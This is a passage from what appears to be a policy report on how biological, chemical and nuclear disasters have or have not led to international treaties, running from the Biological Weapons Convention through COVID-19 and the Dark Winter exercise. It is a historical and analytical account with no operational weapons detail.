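Britain had proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in July 1969, four months before Nixon's announcement. The Soviet Union wanted one treaty for both chemical and biological weapons. The negotiating history in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* explains that the United States preferred the British approach because biological weapons looked like an easier problem. Many armies kept chemical weapons to deter chemical attacks and would not give them up without reliable assurance that others were doing the same.

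Talks stayed deadlocked through 1970, even though Nixon had already renounced biological weapons. In March 1971 the Soviet Union suddenly accepted a treaty on biological weapons alone. The superpowers submitted identical drafts that August, and in December the UN General Assembly approved the text by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it considered the controls inadequate. China, which had not taken part in the talks, called the treaty a "sham". Nixon's renunciation probably helped, but the British proposal came before it and the Soviet change of position came 16 months after it.

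The Soviet Union would not accept inspections, so the treaty could not include them. The final text omitted even Britain's modest proposal that the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks. Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025) recounts that non-aligned states wanted strict verification but had to put off their demands because of Cold War tensions.

Western governments didn't push hard for inspections either. Under Article I of the Convention, an activity's legality depends on its purpose. A state may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, but not types or quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". An inspector who finds a tank of bacteria therefore still has to work out what it is for. CBW Events explains that many governments believed a biological ban, unlike a chemical one, could do without intrusive checks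 and so be concluded quickly, which was a reasonable risk if states had little interest in the weapons.

A U.S. government paper on a possible chemical weapons treaty, later published by the Department of State, called the Convention's verification measures "minimal". Members can consult each other about a suspected violation or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, as Russia does now. No state lodged such a complaint until 2022, when Russia made accusations about laboratories in Ukraine and the Council declined to investigate. The Convention also promises help to any member that the Council finds to be in danger from a violation. *The Meaning of ‘Emergency Assistance’* (Zanders, 2018) counts this provision among the Convention's more obscure ones.

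As with nuclear agreements, rivals agreed to the Convention when they thought they were giving up little. American officials correctly judged that their own army had little need for biological weapons, but wrongly assumed that the Soviet army felt the same.

### Sverdlovsk and the Oregon salad bars

In April 1979, anthrax killed more than sixty people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, according to EBSCO's *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972*. Spores had accidentally escaped from a military plant, which was evidence that the Soviet Union was breaking the Convention. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and repeated the claim when the United States asked for an explanation in 1980.

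Outsiders couldn't settle the question. Meselson visited Moscow in 1986 and found the meat story plausible. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Meselson then led a team that mapped the victims and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

In 1986 the Convention's members agreed to exchange information each year about their laboratories and about unusual outbreaks, partly because of suspicion about the accident at Sverdlovsk seven years earlier. But a government can leave out anything it wants to hide, or send nothing.

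The Oregon attack of 1984 drew even less of a response. Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella on salad bars in ten restaurants in The Dalles, a small town near their commune, to test whether they could make enough voters ill to win a county election. The attack made 751 people ill and killed nobody. Health officials at first blamed careless food handlers, and the truth came out a year later, when Rajneesh accused his own aides. The group had bought its bacteria from a medical supplier, but Congress did not tighten the rules on such sales.

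In both cases, the public had largely stopped worrying by the time anyone could prove what had happened. A policy window is hard to use if nobody knows about the attack or violation until one year or thirteen years later.

### What the defectors revealed

Wasil and colleagues report that Biopreparat, the organisation at the centre of the Soviet programme, ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed over 50,000 people. It produced anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some agents for delivery by long-range missile. Western governments learned of the programme's scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who fled to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, who fled to the United States in 1992.

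The British and American governments first raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev instead of complaining to the Security Council, because they did not want to embarrass a leader who was ending the Cold War. In September 1992 Britain, the United States and Russia announced that they would open their biological sites to one another. Visitors could go to any non-military site at any time, and visits to military sites would follow.

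The visits to civilian sites took place in 1993 and 1994, and Russian officials toured plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer. But the three governments could not agree on terms for visiting the military sites. The visits had stopped by the mid-1990s, and Russia's main military laboratories have remained closed to foreign inspectors.

Conditions for inspection were unusually good because Russia had admitted the violation, it needed Western money, and relations were good. Perhaps its generals feared that inspectors would see legitimate secrets, an example of the transparency-security trade-off. They may also have had illegal work to hide. Outsiders find it hard to tell these two explanations apart, which is one reason suspicion of Russia never went away.

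The discoveries led to formal negotiations. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, credits the revelations about Soviet and Iraqi weapons, along with the recent success of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for new interest in verification. The United States had blocked negotiations in 1991, arguing that nobody could verify compliance with the Convention, and had agreed only to a technical study. The Clinton administration shared these doubts but thought that more openness might still deter cheating. In 1994 the members set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol, a binding supplementary treaty to strengthen the Convention.

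### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo believed the world was about to end and wanted weapons for the final war. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from the roof of their building in Tokyo, but they had used a harmless vaccine strain, so nobody fell ill. Police didn't realise for years that it had been an attack. The cult then made sarin, a nerve agent, and used it to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. In March 1995 it released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

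Japan's parliament reacted within weeks. In April 1995 it banned the manufacture and possession of sarin and passed the law Japan needed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it ratified that September. A 1999 law let the authorities monitor groups that had committed mass murder.

The United States also changed its law. The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of April 1996 required the health department to list the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, later known as "select agents", and to regulate their shipment. Congress passed it partly in response to the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people a month after the Tokyo attack. Another reason was the case of Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man who obtained plague bacteria by post in May 1995. Prosecutors could charge him only with fraud, because owning the bacteria wasn't a crime.

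The attacks had no comparable effect on the protocol. Negotiations had begun in January 1995, two months before the subway attack, and continued for more than six years. The talks concerned state weapons programmes, whereas Aum was a wealthy cult that had made a nerve agent but failed at germ warfare. The obvious gaps were in national laws, which each government could fix alone.

### The year 2001

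By the spring of 2001 the negotiators had a 343-page draft with many disputed phrases in brackets. Their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, turned it into a 218-page compromise text. Under it, governments would declare certain laboratories and plants, and a new organisation would visit some of them at random. The organisation could also investigate a site or an outbreak if a member made an accusation. These measures were meant to make a government considering cheating less confident that it could hide the work.

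In July 2001, most of the roughly 55 governments that took an active part were willing to work from Tóth's text. The British government told parliament on 12 July that it would press for completion (Hansard, 2001). On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the text, even with changes (Washington File, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). The Acronym Institute reported that some described this as "shutting the door". The session ended in August without a protocol.

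On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, including one that had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. A week later al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington. The first known anthrax letters, sent to news organisations, were postmarked 18 September.

The first victim, a photo editor in Florida, died on 5 October 2001. Four days later someone posted more letters, this time to two senators. The letters infected 22 people in all, 11 of them through the lungs. Five died, the last in November. Early tests suggested that the powder resembled anthrax from the old American weapons programme. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked at the army's biodefence laboratory, had sent the letters alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence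 by itself didn't prove the case.

In November, George W. Bush proposed that every member of the Convention make biological weapons work a crime at home and that the UN set up a procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks. On 19 November, at the members' five-yearly review conference in Geneva, the American delegate John Bolton accused Iraq, North Korea and several other named states of breaking the treaty.

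On 7 December, the last day of the conference, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. Its European allies said they had received no warning. The delegates could not agree on a final declaration and suspended the conference for a year. When they returned, they settled for annual meetings on narrower subjects, such as laboratory security, with no mandate to negotiate anything binding.

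### Laws, laboratories and money

The United States had been tightening its own laws since 1990, and after the letters it moved much faster.

| Year | US law | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act | Made it a crime to develop or possess biological weapons |
| 1996 | Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act | Rules for laboratories that ship select agents |
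| 2001 | Patriot Act | A ban on certain people possessing select agents, and a crime of holding amounts that no peaceful purpose justifies |
| 2002 | Bioterrorism Act | Registration for every laboratory that holds select agents, and security checks on its staff |
| 2004 | Project BioShield Act | $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs |

Before the 2002 law, a laboratory could keep anthrax for years without telling the government, as long as it never shipped any. Afterwards, officials at least had a list of who held what, and the Justice Department checked the people with access.

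Federal spending on civilian biodefence grew even more, from several hundred million dollars in 2001 to several billion a year within two years. The National Institutes of Health increased their biodefence research budget from about $50 million to more than $1.5 billion. Some of this money was also useful against natural diseases, so it's hard to say how much was a response to terrorism.

The expansion greatly increased the number of people who handled dangerous pathogens, although new security checks may have excluded some risky applicants. This growth was a drawback because, if the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker was an insider whom the army had trusted for decades.

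Other countries took similar steps. Britain passed a law in December 2001 that let police inspect security at laboratories holding listed pathogens. Exporters also responded jointly through the Australia Group, a forum limited to about thirty supplier countries that coordinated controls on chemical and biological goods. In June 2002 they lowered the size at which a fermenter needs an export licence from 100 litres to 20.

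### Whether the protocol was already lost

The United States rejected the protocol seven weeks before 11 September 2001, so the attacks that year cannot have caused its failure by turning governments inward. The other explanation is that the protocol failed because inspections threatened American commercial and defence secrets.

Mahley set out the American case in his statement. Chemical weapons need ingredients that a limited number of recognisable plants produce, so inspectors can visit all of them. But almost any biological facility of some size could be used to work on weapons, and the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of relevant sites. The protocol would have covered an almost random selection of these, and inspectors would have visited only a random sample of those covered. Most visits would also have been in countries with large biotechnology industries,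 which were the least likely to be cheating.

Mahley argued that the visits could still do harm. A competitor can learn from a factory's layout how a company keeps its costs down, and from its capacity how large the company's market is. A company that refused to show inspectors some equipment would look guilty. The United States also had the largest declared biodefence programme, so it had the most defence secrets to lose. American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce reliable information.

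In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, Mahley was claiming that the protocol would hardly raise the chance of catching a cheat but would expose a lot of sensitive information. If he was right, rejecting the protocol was reasonable, and adopting it could have been worse than having no protocol because it could have created a false sense of security.

Critics thought he was asking too much of the protocol. Washington File (2001) reported that James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador, told Congress it was imperfect but would still improve American security. Even a moderate risk of discovery may deter a government from building a secret weapon, especially if the weapon isn't very valuable. Britain had tested inspections at its own sites in the 1990s and believed companies could protect their secrets.

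The United States was also partly responsible for the weak inspections it could then object to. Mahley acknowledged that the text included several elements the United States had demanded, and some of the safeguards that protected American companies and laboratories also made inspections weaker. Still, this doesn't show that stronger inspections would have worked, and the critics never really answered the point about the number of sites.

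Ward, who later became the American ambassador to the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, argues that the talks would have failed anyway. Russia wanted to define permitted quantities of pathogens, below which inspectors would presume that a site was innocent. It also wanted to ban evidence from defectors, who had exposed its own programme, and to rule out investigations of suspicious outbreaks. Its delegation again blamed tainted meat for the Sverdlovsk outbreak, despite Yeltsin's admission. Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted to abolish the Australia Group and create an international panel that could overrule a country's refusal to export biological equipment. Since the negotiators decided by consensus, any of these governments could have blocked the result.

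This is a serious argument, though Ward can't show what the governments making these demands would have done in the end. Governments often hold on to extreme demands until the last night of a negotiation. On the day of the American announcement, India's delegate said he was confident of concluding a protocol (Sood 2001, *Statement by Ambassador Rakesh Sood*). But Mahley quoted another delegation that had insisted that same week on dissolving all parallel export control groups. Because the United States rejected the protocol, none of these governments had to choose between it and their demands.

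The attacks could have revived the protocol, which makes them a more interesting test of the shared-danger view. In October 2001, a frightening biological attack coincided with a nearly complete treaty and a conference due in Geneva within weeks. Most of the conditions for a policy window were present, yet the American position hardened. One reason is that the protocol's inspectors would have been looking for secret weapons programmes, and would probably not have stopped one scientist with legitimate access to anthrax. The attack also killed five people, and a deadlier one might have changed more minds.

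The attacks strengthened the preference for national action to some extent, but that preference was older. They made biodefence a much bigger programme with more secrets to protect, which made inspections a greater burden for the United States, which already considered them too burdensome. On the day the United States rejected the protocol, a senior American official told reporters that the text was "unfixable" and pointed to the Australia Group as an alternative, according to Washington File (2001). Mahley said that the Convention already obliged its 143 members to punish biological weapons work under their own laws. Bush's proposals in November repeated this idea, and in 2004 the Security Council extended it to every state through Resolution 1540. The United States had to change very little to comply because it had already passed most of the required laws.

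## Comparison cases: chemical attacks, reactor accidents and COVID-19

Biological attacks have mostly led to national laws, and no attack prompted the main nuclear agreements. People who expect a disaster to produce a treaty therefore tend to cite other cases, above all Chernobyl. Governments adopted two binding conventions on nuclear accidents exactly five months after the reactor there exploded.

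Writers on AI governance have compared Chernobyl with the Three Mile Island accident, the thinning of the ozone layer and COVID-19. They conclude that a crisis is more likely to lead to an international agreement under five conditions:

- An established institution can bring governments together and draft a text.
- The evidence of what caused the harm is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Governments' interests align well enough to overcome their rivalries.
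- A workable solution is ready.

### Policy windows

The conditions draw on the work of John Kingdon, the American political scientist who developed the idea of the policy window. *Understanding political priority development for public health issues in Turkey* summarises his account, in which the problem, the solution and the politics develop separately, and an open window achieves little unless somebody uses it to bring them together. Kingdon called people who do this policy entrepreneurs because they invest their time, money and reputation in a proposal.

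Kingdon studied transport and health policy in the United States, so he was explaining how one government decides. A treaty needs several governments to decide at about the same time, and a single shock can lead them in different directions. *Understanding how and why health is integrated into foreign policy* examines how the SARS outbreak of 2003 led the British government to adopt a strategy on global health. Officials had been discussing the subject for years, and ministers also wanted to repair Britain's reputation after the invasion of Iraq. SARS also sped up a revision of the World Health Organization's binding health regulations. Governments had ordered that revision in 1995 and finished it in 2005.

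*Cervical cancer and the global health agenda* points out that global policy windows often coincide with large meetings, such as those of the UN General Assembly. This would make timing partly a matter of luck. But a scheduled meeting isn't enough, as the Biological Weapons Convention's review conference collapsed weeks after the anthrax letters of 2001.

### Three reactor accidents and the ozone hole

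In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radioactivity, but around 140,000 people temporarily left their homes. No treaty followed, but the American regulator changed its rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) recounts that the United States, Sweden and the Netherlands asked the IAEA to prepare a convention on nuclear safety and emergency help. The explanation that the accident exposed only American failings, which the United States could fix alone, is therefore not quite right. An attempt at a treaty on emergency help had already failed in the 1960s. Experts who met in 1982 thought a binding text would take too long, so they recommended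 voluntary guidelines that could later serve as a basis for one. The IAEA issued these guidelines in 1984 and 1985.

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government took almost three days to disclose the accident, while fallout spread across Europe. Negotiators then turned existing guidelines into two conventions in four months. One requires a government to warn others of an accident, and the other sets out how countries ask for and provide help. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986), the Soviet Union had helped to write the guidelines on reporting accidents, so the text it was asked to accept was close to its own. The IAEA's members adopted both conventions by consensus on 26 September, and the United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed them immediately. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's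 *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, the convention on warnings has 136 parties.

The conventions require little of governments. A country has to give warning only if radiation is likely to cross a border and affect another country's safety, and it can insist that other governments keep the details confidential. The Netherlands wanted governments to report any accident that required an emergency response outside the plant, and others wanted the rules to cover nuclear weapons. The conference referred these proposals to the IAEA's board. The Soviet Union refused to compensate Western Europe for contaminated food. Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA, called the text "the common denominator that was achievable today". A convention on the safety of the plants themselves came only in 1994, after the Soviet Union broke up.

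In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to the meltdown of three reactors at Fukushima, and more than 160,000 people fled. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator and Germany decided to close its reactors, but the joint response was a voluntary action plan, which IAEA members endorsed that September (IAEA, 2015). Some governments had wanted binding rules, and others wanted safety to stay a national matter. Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) describes how the IAEA softened its drafts to satisfy both.

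Switzerland tried again in December 2013, proposing to amend the 1994 convention so that countries would have to design new plants to prevent accidents and long-term contamination, and improve existing plants with the same aims. Diplomats cited by The Japan Times (2015) said the United States had derailed the amendment, while its opponents argued that ratification would take too long. In February 2015, all 77 parties accepted a non-binding declaration instead (Bloomberg, *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*).

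Several of the five conditions were as favourable after Fukushima as after Chernobyl. The IAEA still existed, nobody disputed where the radiation came from, and by 2013 there was a text to vote on. Fukushima did much less harm to other countries, which probably explains part of the difference in outcome, but the cost of the proposed rule seems at least as important. In 1986 governments promised to warn their neighbours and organise help, while the Swiss amendment could have forced them to make expensive changes to old reactors. The 1986 conventions had also filled the most obvious gap, leaving only harder problems.

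The causes are harder to separate when comparing Three Mile Island with Chernobyl. Chernobyl did far more damage abroad, but by then governments also had detailed guidelines that hadn't existed in 1979. Either difference alone might explain why states responded differently to the two accidents.

The ozone case does not fully fit the condition about clear causes. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals called CFCs. Most of the conditions were in place. The UN's environment programme had been running talks for years, and the largest manufacturer, DuPont, had come to support international limits. But scientists did not announce the strongest evidence that CFCs were causing the hole until two weeks after the signing. Governments had acted on a broader theory about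 CFCs from 1974, so they evidently didn't need the cause of the hole itself to be settled.

### Gas in the First World War

Chemical weapons are a better test of the five conditions because the conditions weren't based on them and the attacks were deliberate. They also show how governments dealt with chemicals that have ordinary industrial uses.

In 1899 Germany and other powers agreed not to use shells whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops released chlorine from cylinders instead and let the wind carry it to the French lines. The chlorine came from the dye industry. Both sides were soon using gas, which killed about 90,000 people by common estimates.

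The main response was the Geneva Protocol of June 1925, ten years after the gas attack at Ypres and more than six after the armistice. At a conference on the arms trade, the United States proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. Countries without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them helpless against countries that had one. The delegates instead banned the use of gas in war, with wording from a 1922 treaty that had never taken effect. They replaced a restriction on suppliers with a rule for everyone because the countries that bought chemicals had influence over the decision.

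The Protocol allowed countries to keep making and storing gas, and many reserved the right to use it if an enemy used it first. The United States, which had helped start the process that led to the Protocol, ratified it only in 1975. Italy was already a party when it used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. In the Second World War, the armies in Europe did not use gas against each other on the battlefield, probably more because they feared retaliation than because of the Protocol. Germany murdered about a million people, most of them Jews, with the pesticide Zyklon B. The Genocide Convention of 1948, the main new treaty to follow the Holocaust, banned genocide but did not restrict Zyklon B.

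### Iraq and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Iraq began using mustard gas against Iranian troops in 1983 and soon added a nerve agent. UN experts confirmed both in March 1984. Iraq was able to obtain many of the ingredients from Western companies because the same chemicals go into products such as pesticides and ink.

States used all the main kinds of response: national controls, coordination among friendly countries, and a treaty. Each took longer than the last. The United States restricted exports of several chemical weapons ingredients within days of the UN finding. Other governments drew up different lists, so a buyer who failed in one country could try the next. In June 1985 Australia brought together 15 countries, all friendly to the West, to coordinate their controls, which was the start of the Australia Group. A treaty that included the Soviet bloc was not ready to sign until January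 1993, almost nine years after the UN experts reported.

The UN Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons in 1984 without naming Iraq. It named Iraq in 1986 but imposed no penalty, so unclear attribution doesn't explain the delay. Neither superpower wanted Iran to win its war with Iraq. The United States publicly condemned Iraq's use of gas in March 1984 and restored full diplomatic relations with Iraq that November. In March 1988, Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons and killed up to 5,000 people.

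Talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention had begun before these events, and inspections were the main difficulty. In 1984 the United States proposed that inspectors be able to go almost anywhere at short notice. The Soviet Union accepted compulsory inspections in August 1987, seven months before Halabja. The Americans then began to worry about protecting their own secrets, as they had in the missile talks, and supported a weaker version. In 1990 the two countries agreed to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. In 1991 George H. W. Bush dropped the American demand to keep a small stock and the right to retaliate with gas.

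The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with dual use by grouping chemicals by how useful they are in ordinary industry. Nerve agents such as sarin have almost no legitimate use, so the rules on them are strictest. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War but is also used to make plastics, so companies can make large amounts if they declare it and admit inspectors. Chlorine is not on any list, but using it as a weapon is illegal because the Convention bans any toxic chemical intended for that purpose.

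A member can also demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The host has several days before it must let the inspectors in, and it can cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. This arrangement, called managed access, was a practical way to balance transparency and security, though perhaps an untested one, since no member used the procedure in the treaty's first 25 years. Verification has relied mostly on routine inspections of declared plants and stocks. By July 2023 the members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared.

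The end of the Cold War explains the timing of the treaty better than Iraq's attacks do. The talks stalled while the attacks were at their height and advanced once Soviet policy changed. The attack on Halabja did lead more than 140 countries to meet in Paris in January 1989, and the Gulf War two years later made Western governments fear that Iraq would gas their troops. These events probably helped finish a treaty that better East-West relations had already made possible.

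Better relations alone weren't enough either. In the same decade, governments failed to agree on inspections for biological weapons, whose ingredients and equipment are much harder to tell from civilian ones. The chemical industry had also helped design inspections it could accept.

### Ghouta and Salisbury

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred to more than 1,400. The United States blamed the Syrian government and threatened air strikes. Russia blamed the rebels but proposed that Syria, its ally, give up its chemical weapons. Syria applied to join the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September, 24 days after the attack. Two weeks later the Security Council unanimously made the plan binding, and by the following June Syria had shipped out the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had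 declared.

Syria's disarmament was probably the fastest to follow an attack, even though two of the five conditions were not met. The great powers never agreed on who had fired the rockets, and the victims were all in one country. Syria feared an American attack, and Russia stood to gain by preventing one. The treaty and its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), already existed, so nobody had to negotiate new rules. Neither Russia nor the United States gave up anything of its own. This looks much like the cooperation that Coe and Vaynman describe, in which two rivals jointly pressure a third country.

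Syria had not declared all of its chemical weapons programme. Investigators concluded that its forces used sarin again in April 2017, and Russia vetoed an extension of their work that November. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted, over Russian and Syrian objections, to let the organisation itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said it might have more than 100 further sites to check.

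The Salisbury attack in March 2018 targeted Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. Someone put a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet scientists developed, on his door handle. He and his daughter survived, but a woman who had no connection with them died that July. Britain accused Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats, most of them within weeks.

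The Convention already banned the use of any poison as a weapon, but its lists didn't include the Novichoks, so members had no duty to declare them. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals. Russia made a competing proposal with its own additions. In November 2019, almost 21 months after the attack, the members adopted both proposals by consensus, changing the lists for the first time.

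Russia could vote for the change because it did not have to admit anything and no country had a legitimate industry to protect. The change had a modest practical effect. In August 2020 somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was similar to the newly listed ones but not itself listed.

| Event | Response | Time after the event | Conditions missing or weak |
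|---|---|---|---|
| Gas at Ypres, April 1915 | Geneva Protocol, June 1925 | 10 years | Institution and aligned interests during the war |
| Iraq's attacks, confirmed March 1984 | Australia Group, June 1985 | 15 months | Aligned interests between the blocs |
| Iraq's attacks, confirmed March 1984 | Chemical Weapons Convention, January 1993 | Almost 9 years | Aligned interests until the late 1980s |
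| Ghouta, August 2013 | Syria joins the Convention, September 2013 | 24 days | Agreed attribution, harm across borders |
| Salisbury, March 2018 | Longer chemical lists, November 2019 | Almost 21 months | Agreed attribution, aligned interests |

Existing institutions and ready solutions explain the responses in these cases fairly well, since the two quickest responses that included rivals both used a treaty already in force. Clear attribution and harm across borders explain them less well. Iraq's attacks met both conditions for years without producing a treaty. Ghouta led to disarmament within weeks, although it met neither condition. These conditions may matter more for accidents, where the neighbours' anger is the main pressure on the country responsible. After an attack, a government may not care how clear the evidence is if its ally is the culprit, and a threat of force can prompt a response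 even without harm across borders.

### COVID-19 and a disputed origin

COVID-19 is a useful comparison because governments still disagree about how it began, which could easily happen after an AI-assisted outbreak as well. It was not an attack, and no one has proved that it was an accident.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments put their own populations first. From early February 2020, the United States barred most foreign travellers coming from China, against the World Health Organization's advice, and by April most countries had some limit on entry. In March, France and Germany withheld masks that Italy, a fellow EU member, badly needed. In April, the World Trade Organization found that 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports, mostly of medical goods. Rich countries later bought most of the early vaccines, and COVAX, the programme meant to share them, delivered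 less than half of the two billion doses it had planned for 2021.

In early 2021 a joint team from the World Health Organization (WHO) and China called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely" as the source of COVID-19, but WHO's own director-general said the question needed more study. In June 2025 a WHO expert group still could not rule out a leak and said China had not supplied data the group had requested. Calling for an inquiry could also be costly. Weeks after Australia called for an independent one in April 2020, China put tariffs of about 80 percent on Australian barley, though it said the reason was unfair pricing.

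WHO's members agreed in December 2021 to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement and adopted it on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding. Much of it concerns watching for outbreaks and sharing medicines, which are useful whether a virus came from an animal or a laboratory. The United States took no part in the adoption because Donald Trump had ordered it to leave WHO in January 2025, partly over the organisation's handling of the pandemic. Rebel News, a Canadian outlet critical of the agreement, reports in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) that, by the American account, the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. The United States has also rejected the latest changes to WHO's health regulations.

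The agreement was still unfinished in November 2026. Countries can't sign it until they settle an annex on sharing samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens in return for some of the resulting products. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to about 20 percent of their output of vaccines, drugs and tests, with at least half of that 20 percent free.

Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the PABS annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the rival proposals from the African countries and the European Union. Both want a network of laboratories under WHO and binding contracts with manufacturers, but they disagree about who should hold the samples and data,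 and about when a company's duty to share begins. Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026) reports that UN members issued a political declaration in October calling for a quick conclusion to the talks. The ninth round ended on 13 November without a final text, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more rounds for early 2027. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect, so it is not yet binding on any country almost seven years after WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency.

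The dispute over the origin is only part of the reason. It damaged relations between the United States and China and gave Trump an argument for leaving WHO. But the annex is held up by an older disagreement. Poorer countries are asked to share samples quickly, and they want a guarantee that they will get the vaccines. Proof that the virus came from a market or a laboratory wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

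### Five conditions from four cases

The main weakness of the five conditions is that they come from the same cases they explain. If each condition can hold or fail, there are 32 possible combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them. A different list, perhaps one that included the cost of the rule, could have explained the same outcomes just as well.

Like the shared-interest explanation of the nuclear agreements, the condition about aligned interests can become circular. In the mid-1980s an observer could reasonably have said that American and Soviet interests on chemical weapons were opposed. The two countries' positions changed within a few years, and the condition can't explain why.

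Using the chemical cases reduces the first problem but doesn't remove it, because the results were known before anyone rated the conditions. A proper test would rate the conditions for a crisis whose outcome is not yet known. The pandemic annex is one such case until May 2027. It has an experienced institution, a danger that crosses borders and two detailed proposals, but the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed and the parties' interests conflict. The five conditions give no clear prediction for it, because they are unweighted and don't specify whether meeting three is enough.

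## Exercises, opinion surveys and forecasts

Researchers can't stage a disaster to see whether governments respond with a treaty, so they use hypothetical ones. In a tabletop exercise, current or former officials play ministers or heads of government and make decisions as the organisers give them news of a crisis. Pollsters ask the public about simpler versions of the problem, and forecasters estimate how likely the crisis is. These methods can cover events without precedent, such as an epidemic that somebody starts with the help of AI, but the participants don't face the consequences of their decisions.

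### Dark Winter

In June 2001, at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington, twelve current and former officials played the US National Security Council in a simulated smallpox attack, with former senator Sam Nunn as the president. CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002) describes the main decisions and the scenario, in which terrorists had infected 3,000 people in shopping malls in three cities and the country had 12 million doses of vaccine available.

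The players gave the first doses to patients' contacts and to health and safety workers in the affected states, and kept some for the armed forces. Six days later there were 2,000 cases and only 1.25 million doses left. The players ordered emergency production and accepted an offer of vaccine from Russia. By the thirteenth day there were 16,000 cases, 1,000 people had died and the vaccine had run out.

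*Dark Winter* (2001), an exercise by the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, scripted how other countries would behave. In the script, Britain donates 500,000 doses of vaccine and Russia offers 4 million. Canada and Mexico ask for American vaccine and later close their borders to the United States. Russia, France and Nigeria also demand vaccine. The Texan decision to stop traffic from Oklahoma was scripted too. The exercise therefore shows what its designers expected of foreign governments. The players had no foreign counterparts to bargain with, so their acceptance of Russian help is weak evidence that rivals would cooperate.

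The players also had little prompting to consider a treaty. The questions in their briefing papers covered vaccine, quarantine, troops and retaliation, but not whether countries should agree on new limits on smallpox research. The designers also drew lessons mostly about domestic problems, such as the shortage of hospital beds and the quarrels between Washington and the states.

The number of cases depended heavily on the assumption that each patient would infect ten others. At that rate, 3,000 initial infections lead to 3 million cases three generations later. If each patient infected four others, which is within the range of some later estimates, the figure would be about 190,000. The designers said they did not intend their assumptions as definitive predictions, but officials may remember the 3 million figure without that warning.

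The Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* quotes Nunn telling Congress on 23 July 2001 that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency." Two days later the United States rejected the proposed inspection protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. The exercise probably had nothing to do with that decision. Nunn's warning is compatible with the rejection, because a government can be very worried about a biological attack and still prefer vaccine stockpiles to inspections.

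### Atlantic Storm

Some of the same organisers held a better test of international cooperation on 14 January 2005. The Center for Health Security's *Atlantic Storm* describes a simulated summit of transatlantic leaders, played by current or former officials from each country or organisation represented. This time, a player who wanted vaccine had to ask another player for it.

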